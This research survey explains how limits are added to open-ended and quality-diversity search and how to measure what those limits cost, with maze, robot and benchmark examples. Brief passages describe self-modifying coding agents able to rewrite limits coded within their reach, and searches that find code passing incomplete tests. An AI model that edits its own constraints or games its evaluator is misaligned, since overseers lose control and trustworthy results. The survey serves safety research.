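# Constraints on open-ended search: minimal criteria, constrained quality-diversity and safe exploration

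## How novelty-driven search works and why it needs limits

Open-ended search is computer search meant to keep producing new and varied results, with no fixed final target. The idea comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers build software worlds in the hope that they will keep producing new forms, as biological evolution does. People now use it in robotics, game design and the automatic writing of programs. The search rewards difference, and a harmful result can be as different as a harmless one, so the people running it have to add limits separately. They may require each candidate to pass a test before it can reproduce (a minimal criterion), collect varied solutions that must all meet certain rules (constrained quality-diversity), or cap the damage a learning agent does while it is still learning how its surroundings work (safe exploration). Each of these limits acts on a particular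 part of the search, so this section describes those parts first.

### The evolutionary loop and the novelty score

Many open-ended searches are evolutionary algorithms. The program starts with a population of random candidates, such as robot controllers or game levels. It tests each candidate, selects some as parents, and makes the next batch by changing one parent at random (mutation) or mixing two (crossover). It then repeats the process with the new batch. In the ordinary version, the test gives each candidate a number called fitness, which measures progress towards a goal, and fitter candidates have more offspring.

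Selecting for fitness can eliminate the steps needed to reach a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when the fingers are pulled apart, so escaping it begins with pushing them together. The push is a stepping stone, a step of little value in itself from which a valuable one can be reached. A fitness function that measured how far apart the fingers were would reject it. Lehman and Stanley propose novelty search, which drops the goal from selection and breeds from the candidates that behaved most differently from earlier ones.

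For that the program needs a measure of difference. The experimenter decides what to record about each test, for instance the spot where a robot stopped, and the range of possible records is the behaviour space. The program also keeps an archive of past candidates that were novel when they appeared. The novelty score of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours among the population and the archive:

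ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The experimenter sets k by trial and error. A candidate that scores above a threshold enters the archive.

Suppose three earlier robots stopped at the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) on a floor marked in metres, and k is 2. A new robot that stops at (3, 4) has its nearest neighbours 3 and 4 metres away, so it scores 3.5. If it stopped at (9, 0) instead, the distances would be 6 and 9 metres and the score 7.5. The higher score would make it a better parent, and with a threshold of 5 it would enter the archive. The next robot to stop at (9, 0) would have neighbours at 0 and 6 metres and score only 3, so the score for reaching a place falls as the search visits it. If (9, 0) were at the foot of a staircase and the first robot to reach it had fallen there, that robot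 would still score 7.5, because the score depends only on distances. Lehman and Stanley describe a similar effect in a two-legged robot. Early in the search, the score rewards falling in new ways, and it rewards walking only once the ways of falling have run out.

Their main test was a simulated maze with dead ends close to the goal. Novelty search solved the hard version in 39 of 40 runs, while selection by closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40 and random selection in 4 of 40. When they removed two of the outer walls, so that a robot could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and goal-based search in 2 of 100. The robot could stop in endless new places outside the maze without learning anything about the maze itself. The result shows that a constraint can help a search, since the walls limited the robot's behaviour and novelty search rarely succeeded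 without them. This is only weak support for safety rules, because nobody placed the walls to prevent harm, and a rule that does prevent harm may cut off useful routes along with dangerous ones.

The results of novelty search also depend on what the experimenter records about each behavior. When Lehman and Stanley grouped stopping positions into a coarse four-by-four grid, the search still solved the hard maze, but it needed about 117,000 tests on average, compared with about 35,000 using exact positions. When they recorded only the distance to the goal, which treats far-apart places as identical, it succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Unrecorded differences don't affect the novelty score, so two robots that stop on the same spot score equally even if one broke a door on the way.

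### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search ignores how well a candidate performs. Quality-diversity algorithms also take performance into account, looking for a collection of candidates that differ from one another and each perform well for their type. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user picks a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as height and weight, and divides the space of features into a grid. The program first fills some cells with random candidates. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the candidate in it, tests the offspring and finds the cell that matches the offspring's height and weight. If that cell is empty, the program stores the offspring there; otherwise, it keeps the faster of the two robots. The resulting map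 holds the fastest robot found for each filled cell, such as the fastest tall, heavy one. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, report that these algorithms usually produce a few thousand solutions, and judge a run by the solutions' performance and the share of the feature space they cover.

Coverage alone doesn't show how much a constraint has restricted a search, because a cell can be empty for more than one reason. Mouret and Clune note that a robot of a given height and weight may be physically impossible, or the search may have failed to find one. MAP-Elites also raises a safety concern because it improves the design in every cell it can reach. If one of those cells corresponds to a dangerous kind of design, the run will tend to return a high-performing example of it.

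### Rewarding a learning agent for the unfamiliar

Reinforcement learning has its own version of novelty search. At each step an agent is in some state, for example a position in a building, and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. If rewards are rare, an agent that acts at random may never meet one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, describe the usual fix, which adds a bonus to the task's own reward:

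rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

The term eₜ comes from the task, and iₜ is the intrinsic reward, which is high in unfamiliar states whether or not they are useful for the task. In a small world, the program can count visits and give a bonus of 1/n or 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, so the fourth visit brings a quarter or half of the first bonus. Counting fails when the state is a camera image, because hardly any image occurs twice. Burda and colleagues instead train one neural network to predict the output of a second, whose random settings never change. The prediction error serves as the bonus, since it is large for images unlike those seen before and shrinks with familiarity. A later variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), combines the two ideas in a bonus that falls as visits increase and as the predicting network improves.

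The bonus strongly encourages exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many traps and points that can be hundreds of steps apart, an agent trained only on the bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms. The best agent trained on both the bonus and points often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Two details of the experiment matter more when the agent is a physical machine. The bonus that Burda and colleagues plotted over one game spikes when the agent loses a life, among other moments, because dying somewhere new is also an unfamiliar event. They also got wider exploration by letting the intrinsic reward continue past "game over". They reasoned that an agent whose future rewards stop at death might become "overly risk averse", when dying in a game only means having to play through it again. That is sensible in a simulator, but for a robot that nobody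 can restart, the same setting would remove what little penalty the bonus attaches to destruction.

### Harm during the search and harm from its results

A search can do damage while testing candidate behaviours. In the comparison runs for *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), a physical robot arm started from random joint angles and often hit itself. One collision was unlikely to break anything, but hundreds could wear out the gearboxes, because each motor keeps pushing for a while before it detects that it is blocked. With 210 runs planned, the experimenters first tried every behaviour in simulation and gave any that collided a bad score instead of testing it on the arm.

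The other harm comes from what the search finds and someone keeps. The testing that produced a weapon design may have been harmless, and the design hurts nobody while it stays in an archive, but someone could later use it. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the example of a system that produces many scientific discoveries, most of them benign but one of them an aid to making a dangerous biological agent.

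Open-ended search can cause harm while it tests candidates and through the designs it produces, and a remedy for one harm may not prevent the other. Moving all tests into a simulator protects the robots' gearboxes but doesn't keep dangerous designs out of the archive. Inspecting every design before release protects the public, but the laboratory's robots may be wrecked by then. Both harms can occur when a candidate passes in simulation and fails in the real world. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) expected many of the near-term risks to come from this transfer, and they proposed a benchmark that forbids running unsafe tests.

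### The argument from indirect control

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search is harder to keep safe than ordinary optimisation because the designer has less direct influence over what it produces. They distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal objective) from the pressure the algorithm applies (the explicit incentives). In ordinary optimisation, the incentives closely match the objective, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer has to guess more about which conditions will lead to something good. If the products can themselves learn, they also acquire drives of their own (agent incentives), which are another step removed from the ideal objective. Biological evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who like sugar and use birth control.

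The designer of such a search is therefore like the regulator of an economy, who sets rules and waits to see what firms do. Tighter rules have a drawback, which Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate by comparing two societies that pursue the same technology. In one, researchers follow any interest and publish everything, including, sooner or later, better methods of doing harm. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, and progress stalls. On this view, creativity and control conflict because the freedom that produces unforeseen useful results also produces unforeseen harmful ones.

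Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape the products of evolution after the fact. Cane toads, released in Australia to control a pest, devastated other wildlife and left the pest alone. The comparison of societies is a metaphor, and in the enclosed maze, search was productive with a limit in place. The tension between limits and productive search is therefore probably real in general but not for every constraint, and its size needs to be measured in each search.

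Sheth and colleagues define an open-ended system partly by its unpredictability: if an observer stops learning at some moment, the system will always go on to produce outputs that are harder for that observer to predict than earlier ones. An approval given today may therefore not cover what the system makes next month. This is a sound argument against approving a system only once, but an output can be surprising without being harmful, and Sheth and colleagues concede that novelty alone does not imply a failure of alignment. Testing each new candidate does not require predicting what the candidates will be, though someone must be able to write a test that catches the harm. Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form a triangle in which gains on two sides must come at the expense of the third. They illustrate this with one fast-growing agent platform and its security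 holes, but do not derive it.

### Search systems in 2025 and 2026

The largest change since the maze experiments is that many systems now vary the parents with a language model, which reads a program and writes a modified one, instead of with random mutation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in Google's AlphaEvolve. The model rewrites some of the better programs, an evaluator that the user supplies runs and scores the results, and the higher scorers become the next parents. On 67 mathematics problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and beat it in several. It is not strictly open-ended, since the user sets a score to maximise, but it uses the same methods as open-ended search to maintain variety. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026),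 its program database uses either separate sub-populations or MAP-Elites with features such as program length.

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. In its report on the release, InfoQ (2026) warned that teams must build a scoring program that captures every property they care about, because the search can otherwise find fast code that is wrong in ways the tests miss.

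Language models now also help judge what counts as interesting. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argued that hand-made formulas for novelty invite trivial variation, such as an agent endlessly rearranging silverware. They instead asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, and multiplied the sampling weight of tasks the model judged boring by 0.001. This fixes the problem of the empty space outside the maze, but it does not address harm, because the goal in the instructions was "as many interestingly different skills as possible" and a dangerous skill can be very interesting.

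*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the system closest to the open-ended ideal, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Each new agent takes a programming test, and the archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones because either may be a stepping stone to better agents. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50% with the underlying language model unchanged. An agent enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code. This pass-or-fail condition on reproduction keeps the search going but does not make it safe. For safety, the experimenters relied on an isolated computing environment and human oversight.

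They also prevented the agents from changing the outer loop, which selects parents and maintains the archive. Other designers have begun to remove that restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists systems, including one called Hyperagents, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a software agent that rewrites its own tools while working on a task. If a limit is written into code that the candidates can edit, the search can change the limit too.

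## Deciding what to forbid, where to enforce it and how to measure the cost

A limit on an open-ended search usually begins as a sentence such as "don't break the robot" or "don't make anything toxic". Someone then has to turn it into a check that a program can run, decide when in the search to apply the check, and measure how many useful results the search loses because of it. These steps affect one another. If the only way to check a candidate is to run it, the check comes too late to protect the equipment.

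### Writing the constraint as a test

The simplest constraint is a yes-or-no test, such as whether the robot hit a wall. A graded constraint also measures the size of the violation, such as how far a collision at 0.3 metres per second exceeds a limit of 0.1. A budget caps a total, such as five collisions in the whole run. A candidate is feasible if it meets all the constraints and infeasible otherwise.

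A graded measure of constraint violation gives the search more information than a yes-or-no test. Two controllers that hit the wall both fail a yes-or-no test, but a graded measure can show that one barely touched it and so may be the better parent. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, point out that the grade sometimes exists on only one side of the limit. If a program must finish within 10 seconds and the user stops it at that point, the user can learn how much time a passing program had to spare, but not how long a failing one would have taken.

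Le Digabel and Wild also ask whether checking a constraint requires running the candidate. The design shows whether a robot's leg is shorter than 20 centimetres, but finding out whether the robot falls requires a test, or at least a prediction. They call a constraint relaxable if the simulator's outputs are still meaningful when a candidate breaks it. For example, a simulator might raise a flag when a toxicity level is reached while the rest of its output remains valid, so a search can pass through toxic candidates on its way to a harmless one. Those candidates would still be poisonous in a laboratory, so "relaxable" does not mean "safe to break".

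In *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) distinguish safety constraints from ordinary ones. A search may break an ordinary constraint any number of times and waste only a test each time, but breaking a safety constraint causes an irreversible loss, such as a wrecked machine or an injured patient. They give each search a safety budget, which is the number of unsafe tests it may run before it has to stop. The budget is usually zero or a small whole number, depending on how many spare machines there are. In one study they describe, experimenters looked for electrical stimulation settings for rats with spinal cord injuries. The budget was zero because a bad setting would have set back the animal's recovery.

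Measurements are noisy, so a threshold also needs a margin. Kim and colleagues required the known safe candidates that start each search to have a true value at least 1.96 noise standard deviations above the limit. With a limit of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the true value must be at least 10.196.

A language model can now write some of these tests. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) wanted a simulated cheetah robot to learn varied movements without flipping over. They described the robot's sensors to ChatGPT or Claude and asked for a scoring function. The resulting function counted any front-tip angle over 1.57 radians (90 degrees) as a flip. When the robot had only camera images, they used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to compare each image with "agent flips over" and "agent stands normally".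 Comparing images with text makes it easy to state a rule that is hard to put into numbers. But each score covers a single moment, so the test can miss a harm that consists of a sequence of harmless-looking steps.

All of these tests detect only the harms that somebody thought to define, so a report of "no violations" doesn't rule out others. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) uses the example of a robot that reaches its destination but knocks over an expensive vase on the way. A designer could add a penalty for the vase, but can't realistically anticipate every object that a robot might break.

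### The five enforcement points

A rule can apply when a search generates, tests, reproduces or stores candidates, or at release, when someone takes the results to use them. The stage at which it applies determines whether it can prevent harm during the search, harm from the results, or both.

| Enforcement point | What the rule does | Harm during the search | Harm from the results |
|---|---|---|---|
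| Generation | Makes some candidates impossible to propose | Stops it if the design alone reveals the danger | Stops it on the same condition |
| Testing | Blocks a candidate before it runs, or halts it partway | Stops it as far as the prediction or the halt works | Keeps blocked candidates out, if the search also discards them |
| Reproduction | Denies a candidate offspring | Comes too late for the first case; may make later ones rarer | Makes dangerous designs less likely, but may leave some in the archive |
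| Storage | Leaves a tested candidate out of the archive | Comes too late for that candidate | Keeps the design out of the collection |
| Release | Holds a stored candidate back from users | Has no effect | Keeps the design from users, but not from anyone with access to the archive |

**Generation.** Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, used a rule of this kind on a four-legged robot. They narrowed the range of every joint so that no controller could command the legs to strike the body, which removed the need to check for that collision. They also narrowed the sideways range of the hips, which made the robot less likely to turn over but could not rule it out, because turning over depends on the whole movement.

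**Testing.** A rule that decides which candidates to test has to predict what each one will do. Kim and colleagues describe a very simple way to do this, a 2009 method called violation avoidance. The program finds the already tested candidate whose design is closest to the new one. If that neighbour was unsafe, the program discards the new candidate and generates another. The prediction is least reliable when the nearest neighbour is far away, which is often the case in a search for novelty.

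Some algorithms enforce constraints at reproduction, when they choose parents. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a version of MAP-Elites with a yes-or-no success condition, and picks successful candidates first as parents. The condition applies only after a candidate has run. Three algorithms from 2011 that Kim and colleagues review similarly keep unsafe candidates out of the breeding population, but can identify them only by testing them. Such a rule may still reduce later harm, because offspring tend to resemble their parents. How much it helps depends on the machine. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* warns that an arbitrary mutation of a safe controller may be unsafe, and that for some robots most mutations produce bad and possibly damaging behaviour.

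In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026), coding agents work one after another to write programs. The only information that passes between their sessions is an archive of accepted programs, which later agents revise or use as inspiration. A rule on what enters the archive therefore controls everything that later agents can build on, but not what an agent does within its own session.

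Keeping dangerous candidates out of the archive can backfire in novelty search, because later candidates that behave the same way may then score as novel. In the earlier staircase example, the second robot to arrive scored 3 instead of 7.5 because the first was in the archive. If a safety rule keeps the first robot out, and it has also left the population, the second scores the full 7.5, and the search again rewards going to the stairs. A better design keeps a record of the dangerous candidate for judging novelty but bars it from breeding.

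**Release** is the only point at which slow and careful human review doesn't delay the search, but by then any dangerous design the search has found is already stored on a computer.

A rule applied only after testing limits which candidates survive, but not which ones the search tries. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot that loses fitness whenever it breaks a vase. The penalty is correct, and a fully trained robot will avoid breaking vases, but the robot has to break at least one to learn about the penalty. Preventing that first break requires a rule that acts when candidates are generated or while they are being tested.

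This is easy to overlook in a learning agent, where the rule often takes the form of a change to the reward. Yang and colleagues multiply the agent's reward for varied movement by a safety score:

r = f(s′) × r_skill

Here r_skill is the reward for learning distinct skills, and f(s′) is 1 if the new state s′ is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Flipping over then earns nothing, so the agent gradually stops doing it. But s′ is the state the agent has just reached, so the robot is already on its back when it receives the zero reward. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) adds a reward learned from people's preferences between pairs of recorded behaviours. The method switches that reward off at the start of training, when behaviour is too incoherent for the comparisons to be informative, so the agent first explores without that guidance. Both methods may produce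 a safer set of skills, but neither would protect a real robot while it was learning them.

### Measuring what the constraint costs

To measure how much a constraint hinders a search, the experimenter runs the search with and without it, on the same budget. For each run, the experimenter records the number of unsafe tests, the number of cells filled in the behaviour space, the average difference between results, and the number of evaluations used.

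Suppose a grid has 1,000 cells and the rule forbids 100 of them. The free run fills 800 cells, 70 of them forbidden, which leaves 730 permitted ones. The constrained run fills 600 cells, all permitted. The raw count has fallen by 200, or 25%, but 70 of those cells are ones that the rule exists to keep empty. The other 130 are the collateral loss, meaning permitted results that the search no longer finds because of the constraint:

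(730 − 600) / 730 = 130 / 730 ≈ 18%

The divisor is 730 rather than 900, the full number of permitted cells, because the free run also missed 170 of them, and the constraint did not cause those misses.

The 18% is a net figure. If the constrained run also filled 40 permitted cells that the free run had missed, it lost 170 and gained 40. For someone who needs particular kinds of result, comparing the two grids cell by cell shows whether those kinds were lost. Part of the difference will be luck, since two free runs with different random numbers don't fill the same cells either. Repeating each kind of run several times shows how large that effect is. Kim and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times, using the same 20 sets of starting candidates for all of them so that none had a better start.

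The 70 forbidden cells are also a poor measure of how dangerous the free run was, because a cell counts as filled whether the search tested one candidate there or five hundred. A storage rule could cut the 70 to zero without reducing the number of forbidden tests, so unsafe tests have to be counted from a log of every test, not from the archive.

The average distance between results can also mislead, because removing a result can raise it and make the collection look more diverse. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues suggest the mean distance to the nearest neighbours as a measure of coverage when the behaviour space has too many dimensions for a grid. Take four results at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line. Their distances to the nearest neighbour are 1, 1, 1 and 8, which average 2.75. If a rule removes the result at 1, the remaining distances are 2, 2 and 8, and the average rises to 4. The average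 should therefore be reported together with the number of results.

The constrained and free runs must also use the same rule for assigning candidates to cells. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026) describes a search for varied sounds in which a classifier rates each candidate for every cell. The search covered the whole grid from the first candidate when a sound could take every cell where it was the best so far, but coverage ended at 57.4% when each sound could take only the cell that matched it best. Comparing a constrained run under the second rule with a free run under the first would show a coverage loss of more than 40% even if the constraint had no effect.

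Two search methods can be given the same budget in tests or in hours, and the choice can favour one of them. Smith and colleagues gave each version of their robot search two hours. The version that predicted and filtered behaviours ran about 600 tests on average, while the version without prediction ran about 1,400 because it spent no time training a model. Both reached equivalent coverage in the two hours, but the filtered version needed less than half as many tests. On a physical robot, the number of tests matters more than the hours, since every test risks damaging it.

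### Counting feasible and distinct results separately

A search can produce permitted results with little variety, or varied results that are mostly forbidden, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues, 2025) sets 12 problems in the automatic creation of game material, including mazes, puzzle levels, buildings and the rules of small arcade games. For each batch, it separately reports the share of items that meet the quality requirements, the share that differ enough from the rest, and the share that match a user's request, such as a given number of enemies. For mazes, "differ enough" might mean that the solutions are at least five moves apart.

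Khalifa and colleagues tried three simple generators. The first made random items and kept the best 100. The second, an evolution strategy, mutated its items and also kept the best 100 each time. The third, a genetic algorithm, mixed pairs of parents and carried only its best 10 items over unchanged. Each generator had 360 runs, with ten repeats for each combination of 12 problems and three scoring formulas.

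One of the problems asks for a connected maze of 14 by 14 tiles containing a path at least 28 tiles long. The evolution strategy ended every run with 100 feasible mazes, but few if any of them were distinct unless the scoring formula rewarded diversity. Random generation produced many distinct mazes, but none were feasible. Both properties need to be measured, because diversity alone would favor the random generator and feasibility alone would not show that the evolution strategy's mazes could be near-copies.

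The separate counts still don't show how many results are both feasible and distinct. If 60 of 100 results are feasible and 60 are distinct, anywhere from 20 to 60 could be both. To evaluate a safety constraint, the experimenter needs to count the distinct results among the feasible ones directly.

The ranking of the algorithms also depends on whether one counts successful runs or feasible items. The genetic algorithm finished with at least one feasible item in 224 of its 360 runs, the evolution strategy in 191 and the random generator in 32. But the evolution strategy usually had more feasible items per run, because it kept so many of its best items. The genetic algorithm therefore suits someone who needs one acceptable result from a single run, while the evolution strategy suits someone who wants a large stock and can accept a few failed runs.

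The benchmark is a good model for counting but limited as a model for safety. An infeasible game level is unplayable but harms nobody, so the benchmark does not need to record how many infeasible levels a generator tried along the way.

### When the free run is too dangerous

The comparison requires a free run, which may be impossible on a real machine. Smith and colleagues let their robot try new behaviours within half a metre of the centre of its training area, and ended the run if it got more than 75 centimetres away. Plain MAP-Elites had nothing to bring the robot back, and its runs ended after about 100 tests on average, as did those of a version without the recovery step. Their archives were much poorer than those of the versions with recovery, but they came from at most a sixth as many tests. The results therefore show that the free search needed a person to carry the robot back, but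 not how much variety the safety rules removed. Measuring that would require comparing the first 100 tests of each version.

The usual substitute is simulation, where a free run can crash any number of times. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* notes that most simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics contain only what the task requires, such as walls and a light switch, so the robot cannot damage itself or anything else. A free run in such a world records no unsafe tests, no matter how risky the search is. The paper suggests adding hazards, such as deep holes or fragile objects in a maze.

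The simulator may also be wrong about which behaviours are harmful. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a way to estimate this without a robot, which is to run the search in a crude simulator and then test the results in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. The second simulator can simply be a copy of the first with some physical constants changed. The share of candidates that appeared safe in the first simulator but fail in the second gives a rough idea of how far to trust the first. They accept that this is only a partial substitute for testing in reality, since both simulators may leave out the same thing.

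### The selective discovery tests

Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed two tests of whether a search can find what its designers want and avoid what they don't. They called this problem selective discovery.

Their first test uses an innovation engine, a MAP-Elites search that produces images and tries to find a good example for each of many categories. The experimenter lists wanted and unwanted categories, and the search has to reach a high score in every wanted category without ever discovering a high-scoring image in an unwanted one. The search controls which cells it breeds from, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it might use similarities in meaning between categories, for instance by not breeding from the neighbours of an unwanted category. But those neighbours may also be stepping stones to a wanted category.

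The second test is simpler. A novelty search must find as many different robot policies as it can without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. The safety budget is therefore zero, so rules that act only after a policy has been tested cannot be used.

Nobody seems to have published results from either test exactly as proposed, but some later experiments come close. The closest to the wall test is in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022), which used a simulated six-legged robot. The program learned to predict where each new way of walking would take the robot, and discarded any predicted to end outside a safe circle with a radius of two metres. Over 10,000 trials, an ordinary quality-diversity search took 908 steps outside the circle on average, a search that used the predictions only to find good candidates took about 1,040,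 and the filtered search took 1. The filtered search also covered slightly more of the behaviour space than the search with unfiltered predictions, so there was no sign of a collateral loss.

The result is strong, but the problem was easier than the one Ecoffet and colleagues set. The robot had a map of the dangerous area from the start. The danger also depended on where the robot stood rather than on the gait itself, since a gait that leads out of the circle from its edge is harmless at the centre. The rule therefore made no cell of the grid permanently off limits, and the search could postpone a risky gait until the robot was somewhere safer. In the wall test, by contrast, a policy that always hits the wall is lost for good, along with any useful policy that could have descended from it. Lim and colleagues also tried rooms with up to 15 columns, where the filtered search kept pace with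 a version whose robot went back to the start after every collision.

The closest work to the first test is in reinforcement learning, where several groups have given an agent examples or descriptions of both wanted and unwanted behaviour. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) trains a network on fewer than eight videos and uses it to weight the agent's reward. Yang and colleagues compared that method on the cheetah robot with their own, which guides the agent with text descriptions. An unguided agent flipped over in more than 70% of episodes and the video-trained agent in more than 35%. The text-guided agent had the lowest rate of the methods that learned to move around. All three covered about the same range of positions. Two other methods rarely flipped, but only because they had barely learned to move, so they would have looked very safe without the measurement of coverage.

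In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues marked off part of the floor as hazardous and combined the measures into one, "safe state coverage", which is the safe area visited minus the hazardous area visited. The combined score doesn't show how much hazardous area the agent visited, which is what a safety reviewer most needs to know. An agent that covers 60 safe squares and 20 hazardous ones scores 40, the same as an agent that covers 40 safe squares and no hazardous ones.

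Hussonnois and colleagues measured the two separately, plotting coverage against how well the skills respected the preferences. They also tested the finished skills on 1,000 navigation goals in a room with four hazardous areas. Skills learned without guidance reached 99.5% of the goals with an average safety cost of 12.0. Guided skills reached 98.5% with a safety cost of 6.7, so guidance cut the safety cost by nearly half and lowered success by one percentage point. A different algorithm that prioritized the preferences over variety reduced the safety cost to 3.9 but reached only 68.9% of the goals. The feedback in these experiments came from a formula instead of human judges, so it was more consistent than people's feedback would be.

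These experiments examined the skills the agents had at the end of training and did not count the flips and trespasses during it. The proposal by Ecoffet and colleagues forbids those too, since the search must never find a strong unwanted solution, even one it later discards. A full run of the first test would have to score every candidate against every unwanted category when it is tested and keep the highest score in each category. Checking the archive afterwards would not be enough. If each image is stored only in the category it matches best, an image that matches a wanted category very well and a forbidden one fairly well will be in the wanted cell, and the forbidden cell will look empty.

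## Setting a minimal criterion for reproduction

A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail test that a candidate must pass to have offspring. A candidate that passes easily gains nothing over one that barely passes. Lehman and Stanley (2010) brought the idea into novelty search in *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. They drew on biology, where every successful organism meets the same basic requirement of surviving and reproducing, and evolution has found many ways to meet it. Their algorithm, minimal criteria novelty search, searches for new ways to meet whatever requirement the experimenter sets.

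### How the algorithm treats a failure

The algorithm adds a check to the loop of ordinary novelty search:

1. The program runs the candidate and records its behaviour, such as the spot where a robot stopped.
2. It compares the record with the criterion, for instance that the robot must stop inside the maze.
3. A candidate that passes gets its usual novelty score.
4. A candidate that fails gets a score of zero, and the program replaces its recorded behaviour with a dummy value.
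5. The program picks the parents of the next batch from the candidates that passed.

Because of the dummy value, later comparisons don't include the places where failing robots stopped. Dozens of failing robots that stopped just outside the exit therefore don't reduce the novelty of one that stops just inside it.

The zero score also solves a problem from the staircase example, where leaving a fallen robot out of the archive made the next fall look new. Here the second robot to fall also fails the test and scores zero, however unfamiliar the staircase is. This works only if the test catches every fall. If a sensor misses one, the program compares that robot with an archive that contains no falls, so the robot gets a high novelty score and may well become a parent. This is a good reason to leave a margin for noise when setting the criterion.

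### Finding the first candidate that passes

Until a candidate passes, every score is zero and the program has no basis for preferring one parent to another, so the search is effectively random, as Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) note in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*. They simulated a swarm of five robots that had to share one battery charger, and estimated that about 1% of random controllers kept at least one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials. If that were the criterion, a random search would fail 99 times on average before the first pass. If only one candidate in 100,000 could pass, the average would be 99,999. In a simulator these failures use computing time. On real robots each one could be an accident, and all of them would happen before the criterion had any influence on the search.

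The usual remedy is to start with a seed, a candidate that already meets the criterion and can serve as the first parent. The experimenter can design the seed by hand or evolve it in a separate search, though that search can also fail.

A seed that meets the criterion can still have offspring that fail it. Gomes and colleagues point out that under a very demanding criterion, most mutations of a passing parent may break the rule, so the search wastes many of its tests. If the criterion is meant to ensure safety, those tests may also do damage. A strict criterion could still reduce the damage if the experimenter sets it well below the dangerous level. Suppose a robot breaks when it hits a wall at more than 0.3 metres per second, and only robots that stay below 0.1 may reproduce. An offspring that hits the wall at 0.2 fails the criterion but doesn't break, and parents that stay below 0.1 will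 probably have fewer offspring that exceed 0.3 than faster parents would. The experimenter therefore has to judge the rule by how many collisions exceed 0.3, rather than by how many offspring fail the criterion.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tried the algorithm in two simulated mazes. The first was an open maze, where a robot can wander off and plain novelty search does badly. A robot had to end inside the maze to reproduce. The second maze had two goals, and a robot had to reach the first before it could reproduce. In both mazes, they found that minimal criteria novelty search evolved solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or selection for fitness. Gomes and colleagues mention a 2012 study by Kirkpatrick that found similar results in a different task.

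Both criteria were meant to improve efficiency. Neither could have prevented a robot from leaving the maze, because the program checked the criterion only after running the robot. In the open maze, it also checked only the final position, so a robot that went outside and came back would have passed.

The gain in efficiency may not carry over to safety rules. Lehman and Stanley could choose criteria that fitted the task. The solution to the open maze lay inside it, and a robot that had found the first goal had made progress, so both criteria removed candidates that were unlikely to lead to a solution. A safety rule removes candidates because they are dangerous, and some of these may be on the shortest route to a good solution.

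### How strictness affects variety

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied the difficulty of a criterion and measured the effect on the search. They used Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. Each creature's body is a small evolved image, steered by an evolved neural network. To reproduce, a creature has to move away from its birthplace, find ground with colours similar to its own, and try to settle there, which Soros and colleagues call planting. The program sorts the pixels of the creature and of the ground into eight colours and compares the proportions. If the match is close enough, the creature stays there permanently, covers the ground with its own colours and has offspring. Creatures do not compete on fitness or novelty. The program keeps the 100 most recent successful planters in a queue,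 and they take turns to reproduce.

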